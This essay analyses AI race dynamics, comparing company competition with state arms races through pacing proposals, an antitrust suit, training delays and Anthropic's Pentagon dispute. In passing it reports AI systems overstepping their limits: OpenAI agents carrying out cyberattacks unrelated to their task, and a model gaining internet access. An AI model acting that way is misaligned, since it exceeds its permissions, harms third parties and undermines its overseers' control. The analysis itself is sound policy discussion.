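In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in Davos whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open their July paper with this exchange. The answers fit a trust dilemma, but they were not binding, and the head of a company that intended to race could have said the same.

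Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a statement published in July. More than 1,300 people signed it. The statement is direct testimony from people who see decisions about speed being made that rivalry affects those decisions. It does not show how much safety work the companies skipped.

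Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that had nothing to do with their task. His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
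2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. If that step works as intended, it addresses the problem of hidden capability. The second step quickly ran into legal obstacles.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis all responded favourably on the day the essay appeared. On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations,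 but Altman thought companies did not need to wait for one.

Antitrust law exists because agreements between competitors usually hurt customers. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, and the public benefits when they fail to solve it. In a race to the bottom on safety, by contrast, the public loses along with the companies, but a court may find it hard to tell a genuine safety agreement from one that protects profits.

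The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. In theory this allows pacing without a contract, because each company in Fudenberg and Koh's model slows down on seeing the other do so. But companies that are already racing must come to expect restraint from each other, and the obvious way is to talk, which the lawsuit challenges.

A law would remove this difficulty, but President Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

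OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them had gained limited access to the internet. Because the pause responded to a fault in the company's own system, it does not show whether the company would hold back because of a danger it shares with its rivals.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had chosen to delay pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies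 are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, called the essay that announced the delay a step in the right direction, but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. A six-week delay may hurt one company considerably while changing little for the world, because its rivals carry on.

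On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only once they can show adequate safeguards (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text. This would be fairly easy to test, but a company could make a model more dangerous without improving its predictions, for instance by connecting it to better tools. OpenAI proposed a joint limit rather than a matching delay, so these events do not yet show one company's restraint leading to another's.

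### Companies and states compared

| | States | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of players** | Two in most models; in practice two great powers and many smaller ones | Two in the most detailed models; in practice several American companies a few months apart, with Chinese companies behind them |
| **Cost of losing** | Loss of influence or territory, or defeat in war | Loss of customers, investors or the whole business |
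| **Who can enforce an agreement** | Nobody above the states themselves | Governments and courts, though antitrust law may forbid the agreement |
| **What rivals can observe** | Budgets, purchases, large sites and exercises, but little about software | Released products and published research, but not the newest internal models |
| **Kind of evidence** | Statistics on past arms races, historical cases, budgets, models and experiments | Models, one experiment with people, and the companies' own statements and actions |
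| **Maturity** | Arms race models since 1935 and statistical tests since 1979 | Patent race models since about 1980, but work on AI companies mostly since 2019 |

The longer history of research on states is only a limited advantage, because that research concerns weapons that researchers could count and mainly examines whether arms races lead to war. Researchers have little data on whether rival states or rival companies cut safety precautions in AI.

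Such data would probably be easier to collect about companies than about armies. An evaluator with an employee's access could record how long a company tests each model, and whether testing gets shorter when a competitor is about to release something. Regulators could require companies to keep such records, while an army would normally classify them.

A defeated country may have no second chance, whereas a bankrupt company's staff can find other jobs and its investors can put their remaining money elsewhere. This suggests that states would take greater risks to avoid losing. But companies may well be under more pressure in day-to-day decisions, because a company can go bankrupt within a year or two of falling behind, while a great power with nuclear weapons can usually survive having worse software than its rival.

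### Which results carry over from companies to states

The basic games apply to both companies and states, because they depend only on how the players rank the outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. However, their model assumes that two companies both earn more when they advance together. This is reasonable for companies that sell useful products, but two armies that improve their targeting software at the same rate may end up no safer than before.

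Extending the paper's formula to such a case, with *α* equal to *β*, reduces the lower boundary to zero. Two purely military rivals would then prefer mutual pacing at any level of shared risk, although they might still race out of distrust. Military AI also has civilian value, which raises the boundary again. The model therefore implies, as the simpler games do, that states should find it easier to limit a particular weapon than AI in general.

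The result on hidden capability probably applies more strongly to states than to companies. A company eventually has to release a product to earn money from it, and its rivals can then test it. An army may keep a system secret until it uses it in a war, so a rival could take many years to find out about it. It is also hard to imagine a Chinese or American weapons laboratory giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

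The assumption that a disaster would harm every competitor applies to only some military uses. Like the same assumption in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it fits an escaped superintelligence much better than a faulty drone.

Remedies that rely on a government, such as fines, approved mergers and compulsory test reports, do not carry over to rivalry between states. Askell and colleagues' five conditions remain useful to diplomats, but states have to bring them about on their own. For instance, a state can make its forces harder to destroy, so that it loses less if it is careful and its rivals are not.

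Jervis's suggestion that rival states divide a large bargain into small steps also suits companies well. For example, two companies could each delay one training run by a few weeks and let evaluators confirm the delays before either risked a longer one.

### How the two rivalries feed each other

Companies often cite competition between states to argue against regulation of themselves. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and warned that burdensome state laws could benefit China. Amodei supports regulation, but he rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted by Lifland). The argument has some merit, since a law that binds only American companies does not slow Chinese ones. It is also convenient for the companies, because they can use it against almost any rule,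 whether or not the rule would cause the country to lose its lead.

The size of that lead limits how much American companies can slow down by themselves. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but he estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, a slowdown in the United States alone could use up the whole lead before providing the time he wants. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. Chinese companies might also slow down somewhat without an agreement, because they learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

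Governments can also push companies to drop self-imposed limits. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the clearest case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic sold its Claude models for national security work, but its contracts prohibited their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, the same month as the "AI-first" strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. In March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", and the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

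The Pentagon more often gives the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). Anthropic went to court twice, with different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company for refusing its terms, for example by forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with it (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a separate 2018 law.

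The courts ruled on what the law allowed the Pentagon to do and did not decide whether the limits were wise. An army has an understandable reason to resist such limits, since it does not want a supplier to decide what it may do in a war. But one of the limits concerned autonomous weapons. States had failed to agree to negotiate binding rules on these weapons, and for a time a private contract was one of the few restrictions in force.

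Competition between companies weakens their restrictions on military use. If one supplier refuses a use and another accepts it, the first loses the business and the army still gets what it wanted. The supply-chain label increased Anthropic's losses from being careful alone, and other companies will have noticed. If all the leading companies insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have to accept them or use weaker models. But agreeing to do this could bring the same antitrust complaint as agreeing to slow down.
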